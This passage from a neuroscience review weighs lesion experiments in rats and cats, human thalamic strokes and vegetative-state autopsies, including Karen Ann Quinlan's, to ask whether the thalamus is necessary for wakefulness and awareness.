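Ibotenic acid allows a cleaner test because it kills nerve cells by overexciting them but leaves most of the fibers running between them intact. Buzsaki, Bickford and colleagues (1988), in *Nucleus basalis and thalamic control of neocortical activity*, used it in rats and recorded from 16 places on the cortex while the animals moved freely. In a healthy rat, slow waves weaken when the animal walks and strengthen when it stands still. This pattern persisted after extensive damage to the thalamus, including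 the intralaminar nuclei.

The damage suppressed high-voltage spindles, large rhythmic waves that sometimes appear when a rat is motionless. The lesions had therefore disabled at least one circuit between the thalamus and cortex, yet cortical activity still varied with the rat's behavior.

Buzsaki and colleagues also destroyed the nucleus basalis, a group of cells in the basal forebrain that supplies the cortex with acetylcholine. The basal forebrain lies below the front of the cortex and projects to it without passing through the thalamus. Slow waves increased greatly on the damaged side, much as they do after scopolamine, another drug that blocks acetylcholine receptors. The researchers suggest that the nucleus basalis activates the cortex directly and also suppresses the rhythms that the thalamus and its reticular nucleus generate. They think it could be responsible for the general activation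 that Moruzzi and Magoun had discovered. But given what atropine does to people, the slow waves don't show that these rats were less awake.

Fuller, Sherman and colleagues (2011), in *Reassessment of the structural basis of the ascending arousal system*, went further, and critics of the thalamus's role now cite their experiment most readily. Sudden damage near the midline of the midbrain puts animals into a deep coma, but nobody had reproduced that coma by killing only the nearby cells that release acetylcholine or monoamines (transmitters such as noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine). Other cells seemed to matter, and their signals had to reach the cortex somehow. The team therefore destroyed the two most likely relays, the thalamus in some rats and the basal forebrain in others.

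According to Grady and colleagues, the lesions left only remnants of the thalamus at its outer edge or back. The rats still slept and woke for normal amounts of time, and their EEG was largely normal except that it lacked sleep spindles. Fuller and colleagues also measured c-Fos, a protein that many nerve cells make after a burst of activity. They found that losing the thalamus made little difference to how much c-Fos the cortex produced during waking.

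Rats with large basal forebrain lesions were unresponsive. Their EEG consisted of a monotonous wave slower than one cycle per second, and their cortex made little c-Fos even during continuous gentle handling, which keeps healthy rats awake.

To find out what normally drives the basal forebrain, the team injected it with a tracer that nerve endings absorb and carry back to their cell bodies. Much of the tracer turned up in glutamate-releasing cells in and next to the parabrachial nucleus, which lies in the upper pons. When the researchers killed the cells there in other rats, those rats also became unresponsive, with the same very slow EEG and no c-Fos response to handling. Fuller and colleagues concluded that in rats the route through the thalamus may contribute very little to arousal, while the route through the basal forebrain may be critical.

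The c-Fos result shows that the cortex itself was active in these rats, as it normally is during waking. This addresses the main doubt about the athalamic cats, which is that a cat might walk with only its brainstem awake.

### Blocking the thalamus for a short time

Lidocaine works within minutes, before the brain can adapt to a loss. In *Integrated contributions of basal forebrain and thalamus to neocortical activation*, Dringenberg and Olmstead (2003) anesthetized rats with urethane and stimulated the pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem cell group that releases acetylcholine. Two seconds of stimulation replaced the large slow waves in the cortex with fast activity. The researchers then repeated the stimulation with lidocaine in different brain regions.

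Lidocaine in the basal forebrain greatly reduced the activation. It had a small effect in the central thalamus and none in the reticular nucleus. Blocking both the basal forebrain and the central thalamus had roughly the sum of their separate effects, and the stimulation then produced only limited, short-lived activation.

If signals had to pass through one of these regions to reach the other, blocking either would stop them, and blocking both would be no worse than blocking one. Dringenberg and Olmstead therefore infer that the two are parallel pathways. Blocking the smaller pathway makes little difference while the larger one is open, but may stop the signals when the larger one is already blocked.

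Grady and colleagues cite the lidocaine evidence against the thalamus because blocking the thalamus did not prevent long-lasting activation. This is a fair argument that the thalamus is not necessary, but lidocaine in the central thalamus did have a small effect. That effect suggests that the thalamus contributes to activating the cortex, and that a brain with a damaged basal forebrain might need it. The experiment is also a limited test of waking, because the rats were under anesthesia throughout, the stimulation was artificial, and a microliter of lidocaine does not silence the whole thalamus.

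### The routes around the thalamus

Something other than the thalamus must have kept the cortex awake in these animals, because a cortex without subcortical input does not stay in a waking rhythm. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* found that surgically disconnected cortex in people produces these waves persistently, even while the patient is awake.

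According to Fuller, the main route runs from the parabrachial nucleus to the basal forebrain and then directly to the cortex. Each part has some independent support. When other researchers activated the parabrachial cells that project to the basal forebrain, animals spent more time awake. Electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain activated the EEG of cats that were comatose after a cut through the midbrain, so the path from the basal forebrain to the cortex can work without input from the brainstem.

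The basal forebrain contains three intermingled types of cell, which release acetylcholine, glutamate or GABA. The GABA cells appear to matter most for waking. Activating them in mice greatly increased the time awake, and inhibiting them reduced it by 30 percent. Some of these cells also drive fast rhythms of about 40 Hz in the cortex. GABA cells are inhibitory, but they could arouse the cortex by inhibiting its own inhibitory cells. It is less clear whether the other two types also promote waking, because one laboratory found that activating them did and another found that it didn't.

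Another pathway that maintains wakefulness runs through the hypothalamus, just below the thalamus. During the epidemic of encephalitis lethargica that began in the First World War, some patients slept for weeks or months, although most could be woken. Constantin von Economo examined their brains after death and found damage at the back of the hypothalamus. Large electrical lesions in the same region later made monkeys persistently sleepy. Lesions made with ibotenic acid, which kills neurons but spares passing fibers, caused only temporary sleepiness, so much of the lasting effect probably came from damage to those fibers.

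The hypothalamus also has arousing cells. *Supramammillary glutamate neurons are a key node of the arousal system* reports that mice need glutamate from the supramammillary nucleus to spend a normal amount of time awake. Other hypothalamic cells release histamine or orexin, but losing either one has little effect on total time awake. Mice that cannot make histamine are awake only slightly less than normal. People with the classic form of narcolepsy have almost no orexin and fall asleep at the wrong moments, but they are awake for about as long as anyone else.

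Monoamine fibers can reach the cortex without a relay. The locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the upper brainstem, sends fibers carrying the monoamine noradrenaline throughout the brain, including directly to the cortex. Two early experiments suggested that these fibers were important for wakefulness. Electrical lesions in the area they pass through left some cats awake for only 8 percent of the time over the following two weeks. A toxin that targeted the fibers more selectively reduced active waking in some rats to 7 percent for about a week, but experimenters could rouse these rats, which then seemed roughly normal.

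Later experiments made noradrenaline look less important. Researchers used another toxin to destroy most of the noradrenaline fibers in the cortex, and wakefulness did not fall. Serotonin also came to look less important, because mice with almost none of it in the brain have normal sleep-wake cycles if the room is warm enough. Inhibiting dopamine cells in the midbrain has a larger effect, but one well short of coma.

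These routes overlap. In *An early surge of norepinephrine along brainstem pathways drives sensory-evoked awakening*, Matosevich, Regev and colleagues (2025) traced partly distinct pathways in mice from the locus coeruleus to the basal forebrain and to part of the reticular formation. The brainstem's acetylcholine cells, best known for exciting the thalamus, also project to the hypothalamus, basal forebrain and prefrontal cortex, according to *Functions and Mechanisms of Sleep*. Signals from these cells can therefore reach the cortex without passing through the thalamus.

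This overlap may explain why animals stay awake after losing the thalamus, just as they do after losing noradrenaline, serotonin, histamine or orexin.

### Maps of the human pathways

Human brains appear to contain the same routes. Edlow, Takahashi and colleagues traced them in *Neuroanatomic Connectivity of the Human Ascending Arousal System Critical to Consciousness* (2012) using diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves more easily along nerve fibers than across them, so a computer can reconstruct the fibers' likely paths. The team imaged three adult brains, two of them after death, and found the connections already known from animals, along with some pathways out of the brainstem that nobody had described in people.

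By 2024 the same laboratory had produced a much finer map, using brains from three neurologically normal people. Scanning the brains after death let the researchers resolve details under a millimeter across, and they stained the tissue to identify cell groups by their transmitters. They then traced fibers linking these groups to one another and to the cortical regions of the default mode network. They propose that these connected regions together sustain wakefulness in a resting person.

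That network has nodes in the hypothalamus and basal forebrain, so people have the anatomical basis for bypassing the thalamus. But it also has nodes in the thalamus, including several of the intralaminar nuclei. Diffusion imaging can't show which way signals travel along a pathway, how strong they are, or whether the other routes would keep a person awake if the thalamus were gone.

### The parts of the thalamus that survived

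No experiment has destroyed every thalamic cell, so the surviving cells could have kept the animals awake. The table also includes the large lesions made in cats by Starzl, Taylor and Magoun, whose stimulation experiments had given mixed support to the thalamic route.

| Experiment | Animal | Method | Thalamus left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starzl, Taylor and Magoun | Cat | Electrical lesions | Innermost part, at the back | EEG slowed, but brainstem stimulation still activated it |
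| Villablanca | Cat | Suction | Lateral geniculate bodies | Awake in 1 to 3 days; waking EEG after 10 |
| Buzsaki and colleagues | Rat | Ibotenic acid | Extensive damage, including to intralaminar nuclei | EEG still changed with behavior |
| Fuller and colleagues | Rat | Ibotenic acid | Remnants at the outer edge or back | Normal amounts of waking; no spindles |

The suggestion is reasonable for the cats of Starzl, Taylor and Magoun. The surviving tissue lay near the midline and may have included some of the tissue that had responded best to the researchers' stimulation. The suggestion is much less convincing for the athalamic cats, because they had lost the central thalamus completely and kept only a relay for vision. No major theory holds that this relay keeps the brain awake.

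The missing spindles are also evidence against the idea that leftover thalamic tissue kept Fuller's rats awake. The thalamus generates spindles, so their absence suggests that any remaining tissue could no longer perform one of the thalamus's most characteristic functions. That tissue might still have done something else. But anyone who uses it to defend the claim that waking requires a thalamus has to accept that almost any small piece is enough, which would mean that the central thalamus has no special role.

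### Disputes about the parabrachial nucleus and basal forebrain

Fuller's claim about the parabrachial nucleus has weaker support than the claim about the thalamus. Other researchers have destroyed the nucleus on both sides of the brain to study taste and breathing, and Grady and colleagues found no reports of coma in those studies. Another group prevented cells in the region from releasing glutamate. The animals became less likely to wake when carbon dioxide rose, but their ordinary wakefulness changed only mildly.

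The toxin may account for some of the difference. Fuller and colleagues used saporin, which stops cells from making proteins, and attached it to orexin so that it would enter only cells with orexin receptors. But Grady and colleagues point out that it killed cells in the area indiscriminately. They suspect that an unidentified group of cells in the upper brainstem keeps animals awake. In cats, moving a cut by a few millimeters can determine whether the EEG is normal or comatose. A compact group of cells would explain this more easily than a large network would.

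The coma after basal forebrain lesions is also an isolated finding, and Grady and colleagues know of no other report of it. In other studies, basal forebrain lesions made with kainic acid, electrical current or ibotenic acid slowed the EEG, but the animals stayed awake. This weakens the most striking comparison in Fuller's study, which used ibotenic acid for the thalamic lesions and orexin-saporin for the basal forebrain lesions that caused coma. When other laboratories injected ibotenic acid into the basal forebrain, their animals didn't become comatose either, although those lesions were smaller. The use of different toxins could therefore explain some of the difference between the effects of thalamic and basal forebrain lesions.

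Researchers also disagree about which of the parabrachial nucleus's outputs matters. In *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of Disorders of Consciousness and Potential Therapeutic Targets*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dorsal pathway, which they associate with the thalamus, from a ventral one to the hypothalamus and basal forebrain. They write that only activation of the dorsal pathway causes arousal. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment Grady and colleagues cite, in which activating the cells that project to the basal forebrain kept animals awake longer. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the basal forebrain route is less powerful than Fuller's team supposed.

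Even if all of these criticisms are correct, the rats with almost no thalamus were still awake, and so were Villablanca's cats. We would know less about which pathway kept them awake, but it still would not have been the thalamus.

### Whether an awake rat experiences anything

Fuller and colleagues measured wakefulness, so someone who thinks experience consists in a continuing exchange between cortex and thalamus can still argue that the rats were awake but experienced nothing. The c-Fos result does not rule this out, because it shows only that cortical cells had been active, not what they were doing. But the lesion experiments do not support it either, so the argument has to rest on a theory of consciousness.

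Researchers might narrow the gap by testing whether a rat without a thalamus can learn a task that normally requires the cortex, such as remembering after a delay which side last held food. Success would show that the cortex was using information and not merely active. Failure would mean much less, because most of what a rat hears and feels reaches its cortex through the thalamus. The rat might still be conscious of something but fail because it had lost the relevant sensations.

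Generalizing from rats to people is also risky. Divac found that rats cope better than cats after losing the cortex and striatum. The rats move with better coordination, gnaw and still show parts of their grooming routine. He concluded that the lower parts of the brain are more independent in rats than in cats or adult monkeys. If this trend continues in humans, a person may depend on the thalamus in ways a rat does not.

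## Strokes of the thalamus

Strokes sometimes destroy part of the thalamus within hours, so they offer evidence about its role in consciousness that researchers could not ethically get by removing it from healthy people. In an ischemic stroke, a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain, leaving a patch of dead tissue called an infarct. Some people with infarcts in both halves of the thalamus fall into a coma. The vessels that supply the central thalamus often supply the midbrain too, so the coma may result from midbrain damage and doesn't establish that people depend on the thalamus in a way that rats do not.

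### One artery for both halves

Neurologists traditionally divide the thalamus into anterior, paramedian, inferolateral and posterior territories, according to *Anteromedian, central, and posterolateral infarcts of the thalamus* (2004). The paramedian arteries branch off the posterior cerebral arteries near the top of the brainstem and supply much of the central thalamus, including the mediodorsal and intralaminar nuclei.

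Normally a separate paramedian artery arises on each side. *Artery of Percheron Infarction* (Thomas, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes three other arrangements that Gérard Percheron identified in 1973. Both arteries can arise from the same side, or they can branch off an arterial bridge that joins the two sides. In the third, a single trunk called the artery of Percheron leaves one posterior cerebral artery and splits to supply both paramedian thalami and the upper midbrain. One clot in this trunk can damage all of these areas at once. Such strokes make up 0.1 to 2 percent of ischemic strokes.

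In one case, Thomas and colleagues treated a 51-year-old woman with no known illnesses. Her speech became slurred, and then she stopped responding normally. At the first hospital she opened her eyes only to pain and made sounds but no words, and doctors put her on a ventilator. A CT scan looked normal, but an MRI then showed fresh infarcts in both paramedian thalami and the upper midbrain, worse on the left. She had arrived about six hours after her symptoms began, too late for drugs that dissolve clots, so her doctors gave her drugs to prevent new ones.

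She became more responsive over the following days and came off the ventilator after 20 days. Her eyelids drooped, her memory was poor, her right side was weak and she slept far too much. She left the hospital after two months, more alert but still abnormally sleepy.

The drooping eyelids and the weakness probably came from the midbrain, which contains the cells that control the eyelids and the fibers that carry commands to the limbs. Her unresponsiveness could have come from the midbrain, the thalamus or both, and a single case like hers cannot show which.

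### Evidence that the paramedian thalamus matters

Castaigne, Lhermitte and colleagues (1981), in *Paramedian thalamic and midbrain infarcts*, compared the symptoms of 28 patients with the damage in their brains. Four patients had an infarct in the paramedian thalamus on one side, and their main symptoms were changes in mood and behavior. Five had infarcts on both sides and also had disturbances of consciousness. The other 19 had infarcts in both the paramedian thalamus and the midbrain. Their disturbances of consciousness were marked and included excessive sleep, deep coma and akinetic mutism, a state in which a patient seems awake but hardly moves or speaks.

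The symptoms of the five patients with bilateral infarcts suggest that thalamic damage alone can disturb consciousness. But in three of the five, the infarct extended to the red nuclei in the midbrain. Castaigne and colleagues concluded that paramedian infarcts rarely occur in isolation.

Neurologists later used MRI to look for patients whose infarcts seemed to spare the midbrain. *Frequency, clinical presentation and outcome of vigilance impairment* (Fritsch, Villringer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 3,896 ischemic strokes at a Berlin hospital and found 146 patients with infarcts confined to the thalamus, 53 of them in the paramedian territory. Doctors had scored each patient's vigilance from 0 (alert) to 3 on a standard stroke scale, and the researchers counted any score above 0 as reduced vigilance.

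| | Infarct on one side | Infarcts on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 25 |
| Reduced vigilance on admission | 6 (21.4%) | 23 (92.0%) |
| Average duration of reduced vigilance | 0.5 days | 1.9 days |
| Deaths in the hospital | 0 | 7 |

None of the 93 patients with infarcts elsewhere in the thalamus had reduced vigilance. This is the best reason to think that the paramedian thalamus helps keep people awake, because if strokes in general caused the drowsiness, some of those 93 patients would have been drowsy too. The difference between patients with paramedian damage on one side and those with damage on both also suggests that either side can usually keep a person awake without the other.

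However, the loss of vigilance was usually brief. All 22 affected patients who survived were awake when they left the hospital. Some of the seven who died may never have woken, so counting only the survivors may overstate how often patients recovered.

A much larger study also implicates the same region. *Decreased level of consciousness in acute ischemic stroke* (Palazzo, Strambo and colleagues, 2025) covered 6,491 patients in Lausanne, 778 of whom were drowsy or worse at the start. Infarcts in the thalamus and midbrain had the strongest association with reduced consciousness, which affected 27 percent of patients with thalamic infarcts and 37 percent of those with midbrain infarcts. Patients with both were counted in both groups, so these figures don't separate the effects of the thalamus from those of the midbrain.

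### Coma and the brainstem

In *Thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem*, Hindman, Bowren and colleagues (2018) asked whether thalamic damage alone ever causes the most severe loss of arousal. They mapped the infarcts of 33 patients from MRI scans and used hospital records to rate how awake each patient had been in the first 12 hours. The six ratings, from most to least awake, were awake, lethargic, somnolent, obtunded, stupor and coma. A patient in a stupor wakes only briefly, when vigorously stimulated.

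Four patients had been in a coma or stupor, and all four had damage that extended into the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem, at the level of the midbrain, the pons or both. No patient with a purely thalamic infarct had been so severely affected. But Hindman and colleagues found a link between impaired arousal and damage near two intralaminar nuclei, the centromedian and parafascicular, which is consistent with Fritsch's finding that paramedian infarcts make people drowsy.

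Aaron Boes and Joel Geerling led the study and later wrote the review with Grady, which argues that the thalamus isn't necessary for wakefulness. In the University of Iowa's *Study in patients challenges old pathway, suggests better targets for treating coma* (2018), Boes says the finding will "rewrite neuroanatomy textbooks". He also says that doctors who stimulate the thalamus to treat disorders of consciousness have probably chosen the wrong target, and suggests the hypothalamus or basal forebrain, which are part of the arousal pathways that bypass the thalamus. The study didn't test stimulation, and a structure can be a useful target without being necessary for wakefulness.

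The journal published Nicholas Schiff's editorial *Resolving the role of the paramedian thalamus in forebrain arousal mechanisms* (2018) alongside the paper. In its announcement, the university presents the editorial as a sign that other neurologists find the study convincing, but the university is not a neutral judge of how its own research was received.

### The independent test in Turku

Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?*, repeated the test with 15 years of records from a Finnish hospital. They looked for patients who had fallen into a coma or stupor within 12 hours of a stroke and whose condition had no other explanation, such as a seizure or a swollen brain pressing on the brainstem. Of the 52 such patients who had brain scans, nine had infarcts that reached the thalamus.

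Five of the nine patients woke after doctors reopened the blocked vessel by pulling out the clot, although scans still showed infarcts in the thalamus. The other four remained in a coma or stupor and had infarcts that extended into the brainstem. These infarcts overlapped in a small region that includes the pedunculopontine nucleus and the ventral tegmental area, and none of the five who woke had damage there.

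None of the 500 controls did either. These were stroke patients who had not been in a coma or stupor. Thirty-nine of them had infarcts involving the thalamus. In 22 of those 39, the infarct was confined to the thalamus, and only one of the 22 was somnolent.

The five recoveries show that these patients could be awake despite their remaining thalamic damage, but the thalamus may still have played a part in the coma. A blocked vessel stops more tissue from working than it kills, and reopening it in time lets the surviving tissue work again. The tissue that recovered may have been in the brainstem or the thalamus.

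Xie, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior cerebral artery embolism resulting in bilateral paramedian thalamic infarction*, describe a similar recovery in a 67-year-old man who arrived in a coma with infarcts in both thalami and on both sides of the midbrain. Surgeons removed a clot from his left posterior cerebral artery. On the third day he could hold a simple conversation. On the fourth he responded to pain but could not open his eyes, and for some time afterward he had bouts of sleepiness that lasted from a few hours to more than ten. So an infarct that reaches the brainstem doesn't always cause lasting coma either, and its exact location probably matters.

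The 22 controls are also weaker evidence than they look. Jaakkola and colleagues recruited controls from a stroke ward and required their signed consent, so none could have been comatose. Most of the 500 had mild strokes, with a median severity of 1 on a scale that runs to 42. The paper doesn't report how many of the 22 had damage on both sides, and in Berlin that made the difference between 21.4 and 92.0 percent. Fifteen years of intensive care records are better evidence, because they contained no lasting coma or stupor from a purely thalamic stroke.

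### Whether the brainstem damage could be a coincidence

The two studies include only eight severe, lasting cases. If most large thalamic strokes reach the brainstem anyway, the pattern might be unrelated to what causes coma.

How likely this is to be a coincidence depends on the comparison group. In Castaigne's series, at least 22 of the 28 infarcts involved the midbrain. At that rate, four out of four severe cases would reach the brainstem by chance 38 percent of the time, and eight out of eight 15 percent of the time. Among Jaakkola's controls, at most 17 of the 39 infarcts that touched the thalamus extended beyond it. At that rate, four out of four would do so by chance about 4 percent of the time.

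Castaigne's patients probably had larger strokes than average, because neurologists could examine their brains only after death, while the Finnish controls had small strokes. The fairest comparison would be between the comatose patients and awake patients with equally extensive thalamic damage. A larger stroke is more likely to destroy both sides of the central thalamus and to reach the brainstem, so brainstem damage might partly reflect how much of the thalamus the patient has lost.

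Zhang, White and colleagues, including Boes and Geerling, address part of this problem in a preprint, *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*. They analyzed the scans of 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose, and mapped the regions linked to coma, adjusting for the total volume of damage. They then compared statistical models that predicted coma from damage to the brainstem, thalamus, cerebellum and the rest of the brain, in every combination. The model that used only the brainstem and thalamus did best.

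If coma depended only on the brainstem, adding the thalamus to the model should have made little difference. One explanation is that the effects of the two injuries add up, as the effects did when Dringenberg and Olmstead blocked two arousal pathways in rats. A person whose brainstem damage has cut off some arousal pathways may depend more on the one through the thalamus.

Zhang and colleagues go further and call the combined damage "necessary and sufficient" for coma. It is hard to accept that the combination is necessary. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, treat it as established that damage to the brainstem tegmentum causes coma. Of the 52 patients with scans in Jaakkola's search, 43 had no visible infarct in the thalamus, and all had been in a coma or stupor. Some of the 43 may have had a thalamic infarct that the scan missed, since CT often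 misses fresh ones, but it is unlikely that all of them did. Two kinds of damage can predict coma better in a model than one does, even if some people fall into a coma with only one.

### Possible exceptions

One of Fritsch's patients was in a severe coma for 11 days after infarcts in both paramedian thalami. The radiologists found no damage outside the thalamus. If they were right, Hindman's generalization is false, and suddenly losing the paramedian thalamus can be enough to cause a coma.

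Thomas and colleagues' second patient, a 68-year-old woman, raises the same possibility. She was as unresponsive as the first, but her MRI showed infarcts only in the front inner part of both thalami. Her blood also contained too much carbon dioxide, which can itself cause stupor. Her eyelids drooped, which suggests midbrain damage, and her doctors think that swelling or an infarct too small to see may have affected the midbrain.

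The same may be true of some of the patients in Berlin. Eighteen of the 29 with reduced vigilance had trouble moving their eyes, compared with six of the 24 who were alert. Midbrain damage can cause this, although purely thalamic infarcts sometimes do too. The Berlin scans used slices 2.5 millimeters thick, and radiologists only assigned each infarct to a territory, whereas Hindman's team mapped the full extent of the infarcts in its patients.

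Missed midbrain damage is a less plausible explanation for all 23 patients with bilateral infarcts and reduced vigilance. The median score among the bilateral patients was 2, meaning that a patient needs repeated stimulation to wake. (The paper also reports that all of them scored at least 2, but this can't be right if two of the 25 were alert.) Such a patient would be roughly obtunded or stuporous on Hindman's scale, so the two studies may disagree more about the cutoff than about what happened.

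Infarcts confined to the thalamus probably make most people hard to wake for a day or two if both sides are damaged. They seldom cause a coma and, judging by these studies, almost never cause a lasting one.

### What the infarcts spare

A paramedian infarct on both sides still spares the other three territories in each half of the thalamus, and it may kill only some of the cells in the paramedian territory. The findings of Hindman and Jaakkola are therefore consistent with the view that people need at least some working thalamus to stay awake. Jaakkola and colleagues state their conclusion too broadly when they write that "thalamic damage alone" is not sufficient to cause severe impairment, because they have evidence only about the damage that strokes usually do, not about the loss of the whole thalamus.

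Strokes are a better test of the claim that the central thalamus has a special role, because the paramedian arteries supply much of it. If a person woke within days of losing the entire central thalamus, that would be strong evidence against the claim. The studies show that patients woke after damage to the region, but not how much of it any patient had left.

They also rated only arousal, so a patient in a vegetative state could have counted as awake. Jaakkola and colleagues acknowledge that the thalamus may still matter for awareness, and the Iowa researchers suspect that the pathway through it has more to do with attention and awareness than with wakefulness.

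But some of these patients were plainly aware. The 22 Finnish controls with isolated thalamic strokes answered a neurologist's questions and signed consent forms. Xie's patient could converse on the third day. Thomas's second patient could move around and was nearly independent when she left the hospital after three months. Unlike a rat without a thalamus, these patients could talk, and their awareness had evidently survived the loss of at least part of the paramedian thalamus.

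### Drive, memory and attention after recovery

Patients often wake up without fully recovering. Two weeks after leaving the hospital, Xie's patient slept much less during the day but still couldn't move his eyes up or down and had cognitive problems. In research that Xie and colleagues cite, patients with paramedian strokes usually improved over the first year but still needed more sleep than before the stroke. They also continued to have fewer sleep spindles, the rhythm that disappeared from Fuller's rats after thalamic lesions.

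Thalamic strokes often impair memory too. Thomas and colleagues attribute the first woman's poor memory to damage to the mediodorsal nucleus and its connections with the prefrontal cortex. They associate the intralaminar nuclei with attention and orientation, so damage there may leave a patient awake but easily distracted or confused. Some of Castaigne's patients with combined thalamic and midbrain infarcts developed memory problems and involuntary movements only after the disturbance of consciousness.

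The loss of drive can be more striking. *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) describes two patients with infarcts in both paramedian thalami and the midbrain, whose behavior changed markedly although they had no significant difficulty moving. People who lose psychic self-activation rarely begin a thought or action unprompted, but they can often answer a question or carry out a task when asked. Someone who only watched such a patient might conclude that he was barely aware of anything.

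## Karen Ann Quinlan and the vegetative state

Thalamic strokes mostly affect how awake a patient is. Patients in a vegetative state, by contrast, are awake but apparently not aware, and their autopsies often show a badly damaged thalamus. The best-known of these patients is Karen Ann Quinlan, whose life support was the subject of an American legal dispute.

In 1975, when Quinlan was 21, she accidentally took a combination of sedatives and alcohol, and her heart and breathing stopped. Rescuers revived her, and within 12 hours she was opening her eyes in response to sounds. She never showed any other sign of noticing the world. Her parents won the right in court to have her ventilator removed, expecting her to die without it, but she kept breathing and lived for another nine years.

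Quinlan had clear sleep-wake cycles. Her EEG showed mainly low-voltage fast activity when she was awake, and sometimes slower rhythms when she seemed to be asleep. She grimaced, yawned and pulled her limbs away from a pinprick, but each stimulus always produced the same movement, and no movement seemed purposeful.

### What the autopsy found

Earlier autopsies of vegetative patients had often found massive damage to the cortex and a healthy brainstem. Kinney, Korein and colleagues expected the same in Quinlan's brain but found the worst damage in the thalamus (*Neuropathological Findings in the Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, 1994). They had cut the central part of her brain, including the entire thalamus, into slices a fiftieth of a millimeter thick and examined evenly spaced slices.

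| Region | Damage |
|---|---|
| Thalamus | Severe on both sides in most nuclei |
| Cortex | Severe near the midline from the back of the frontal lobe through the parietal lobe, and at the back of the occipital lobes; no obvious cell loss in most other areas |
| Basal ganglia | Cell loss in parts of the caudate nucleus and putamen |
| Cerebellum | Severe throughout |
| Hypothalamus | Confined to the mammillary bodies |
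| Basal forebrain | None in the nucleus basalis |
| Arousal regions of the brainstem | Slight scarring in one midbrain nucleus |

The anterior, ventral lateral and mediodorsal nuclei of the thalamus were among the worst affected. Most of the intralaminar nuclei had severe damage too, but the parafascicular nucleus had only mild damage, and a few nuclei, including the paraventricular, had almost none.

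### Awareness without the thalamus, and arousal without it

Kinney and colleagues concluded that the thalamus is critical for awareness but may be less essential for arousal. Quinlan still woke and slept although most of her thalamus was destroyed. Her parabrachial nucleus, locus coeruleus and nucleus basalis were intact, and these structures are part of the pathways that seem to keep cats and rats awake without a thalamus. Kinney and colleagues acknowledge that surviving cells in the intralaminar and reticular nuclei may have helped to keep her awake.

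Kinney and colleagues argued, partly by elimination, that the thalamic damage explained Quinlan's loss of awareness. Other patients had similar scars in the cortex and cerebellum, and such scars were not known to abolish awareness, thought and emotion altogether. The damaged thalamic nuclei, however, were closely connected to the association cortex, which supports attention, planning and other complex abilities. Damage to one of these nuclei can cause much the same impairment as damage to the cortical area it serves, so losing many of them could resemble losing much of the cortex, even if the cortical cells survived. They also cited patients with tumors, infarcts or degeneration confined to both halves of the thalamus, who developed a dementia indistinguishable from the kind that widespread cortical disease produces.

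The elimination is not very secure, because an injury that is survivable alone may be disastrous when combined with others. Kinney and colleagues themselves thought that thalamic damage was probably not the only cause, and that the parietal scars had contributed by impairing attention. Those scars lay in or near the precuneus, one of the regions that anesthetics suppress along with the thalamus.

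"Relatively spared" also understates the damage to the cortex. Quinlan's brain weighed 835 grams, compared with a normal 1,300, and the thalamus is far too small to account for most of the difference. Havton, Ohara and colleagues (1994), in *The Brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, objected that Kinney's team had relied entirely on qualitative judgments of the tissue. Without counting cells, a moderate loss across a large area of cortex is harder to notice under a microscope than dense scarring in the thalamus.

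### Autopsies of other patients

Quinlan's thalamic damage was typical. *The neuropathology of the vegetative state after an acute brain insult* (Adams, Graham and Jennett, 2000) examined the brains of 49 people who had remained vegetative until they died. The thalamus was abnormal in 28 of the 35 who had suffered a head injury (80 percent) and in all 14 whose brain damage had another cause, such as cardiac arrest. The cortex looked normal in some patients, but every patient had severe damage to the thalamus, to the white matter beneath the cortex, or to both.

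The seven head-injured patients with no visible thalamic damage were vegetative, so an apparently intact thalamus is not enough to guarantee awareness. The thalamus may still be necessary for awareness.

*Neuropathology in vegetative and severely disabled patients after head injury* (2001) provides a more useful comparison, between 35 vegetative patients and 30 who had been severely disabled, meaning they were conscious but depended on others for daily care. Thalamic damage was much less common in the disabled group, but so was diffuse axonal injury, in which violent movement of the head tears nerve fibers throughout the white matter. The vegetative patients might therefore have lost awareness because of the thalamic damage, the torn fibers, or both.

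*Thalamic nuclei after human blunt head injury* estimated the number of cells in several thalamic nuclei, a kind of measurement missing from the Quinlan autopsy. The estimates came from nine people without brain injuries and 31 head-injured patients, ten of them vegetative. The central nuclei had lost more cells in patients with worse outcomes. This makes the association more convincing, but a more violent injury also tears more fibers, so the result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

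### How the thalamus can die from damage elsewhere

Tearing a thalamic cell's fiber can kill the cell. A relay cell has its body in the thalamus and a long fiber that runs through the white matter to the cortex. If a car crash tears the fiber, the part beyond the tear dies, a process called Wallerian degeneration. The cell body loses its contact with the cortex, which normally helps keep it alive. Over the following weeks or months it may shrink and die too, which is called retrograde degeneration. This can also happen if the fiber is intact but the cortex at its far end has been destroyed.

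Widespread injury to the cortex or white matter, such as from a crash, is likely to leave scarring in the thalamus even if the thalamus wasn't damaged directly, because nearly every region of the cortex exchanges fibers with it. A pathologist who examines the brain years later would find these scars. Vegetative patients would therefore often have a damaged thalamus even if that damage played no part in their loss of awareness.

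There is good evidence that this happens. In the cats that lost their cortex and striatum, the thalamus degenerated almost completely, although the surgeons had not removed it. Quinlan's inferior olive, a brainstem nucleus that sends fibers to the cerebellum, had also lost many cells. Kinney and colleagues attribute this loss to the death of the cerebellar cells that the nucleus had been connected to.

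The series by Adams, Graham and Jennett also fits with slow degeneration of the thalamus. Among head-injured patients who survived for more than three months, 96 percent had an abnormal thalamus, compared with 80 percent of the whole group. However, direct damage may also take time to become visible.

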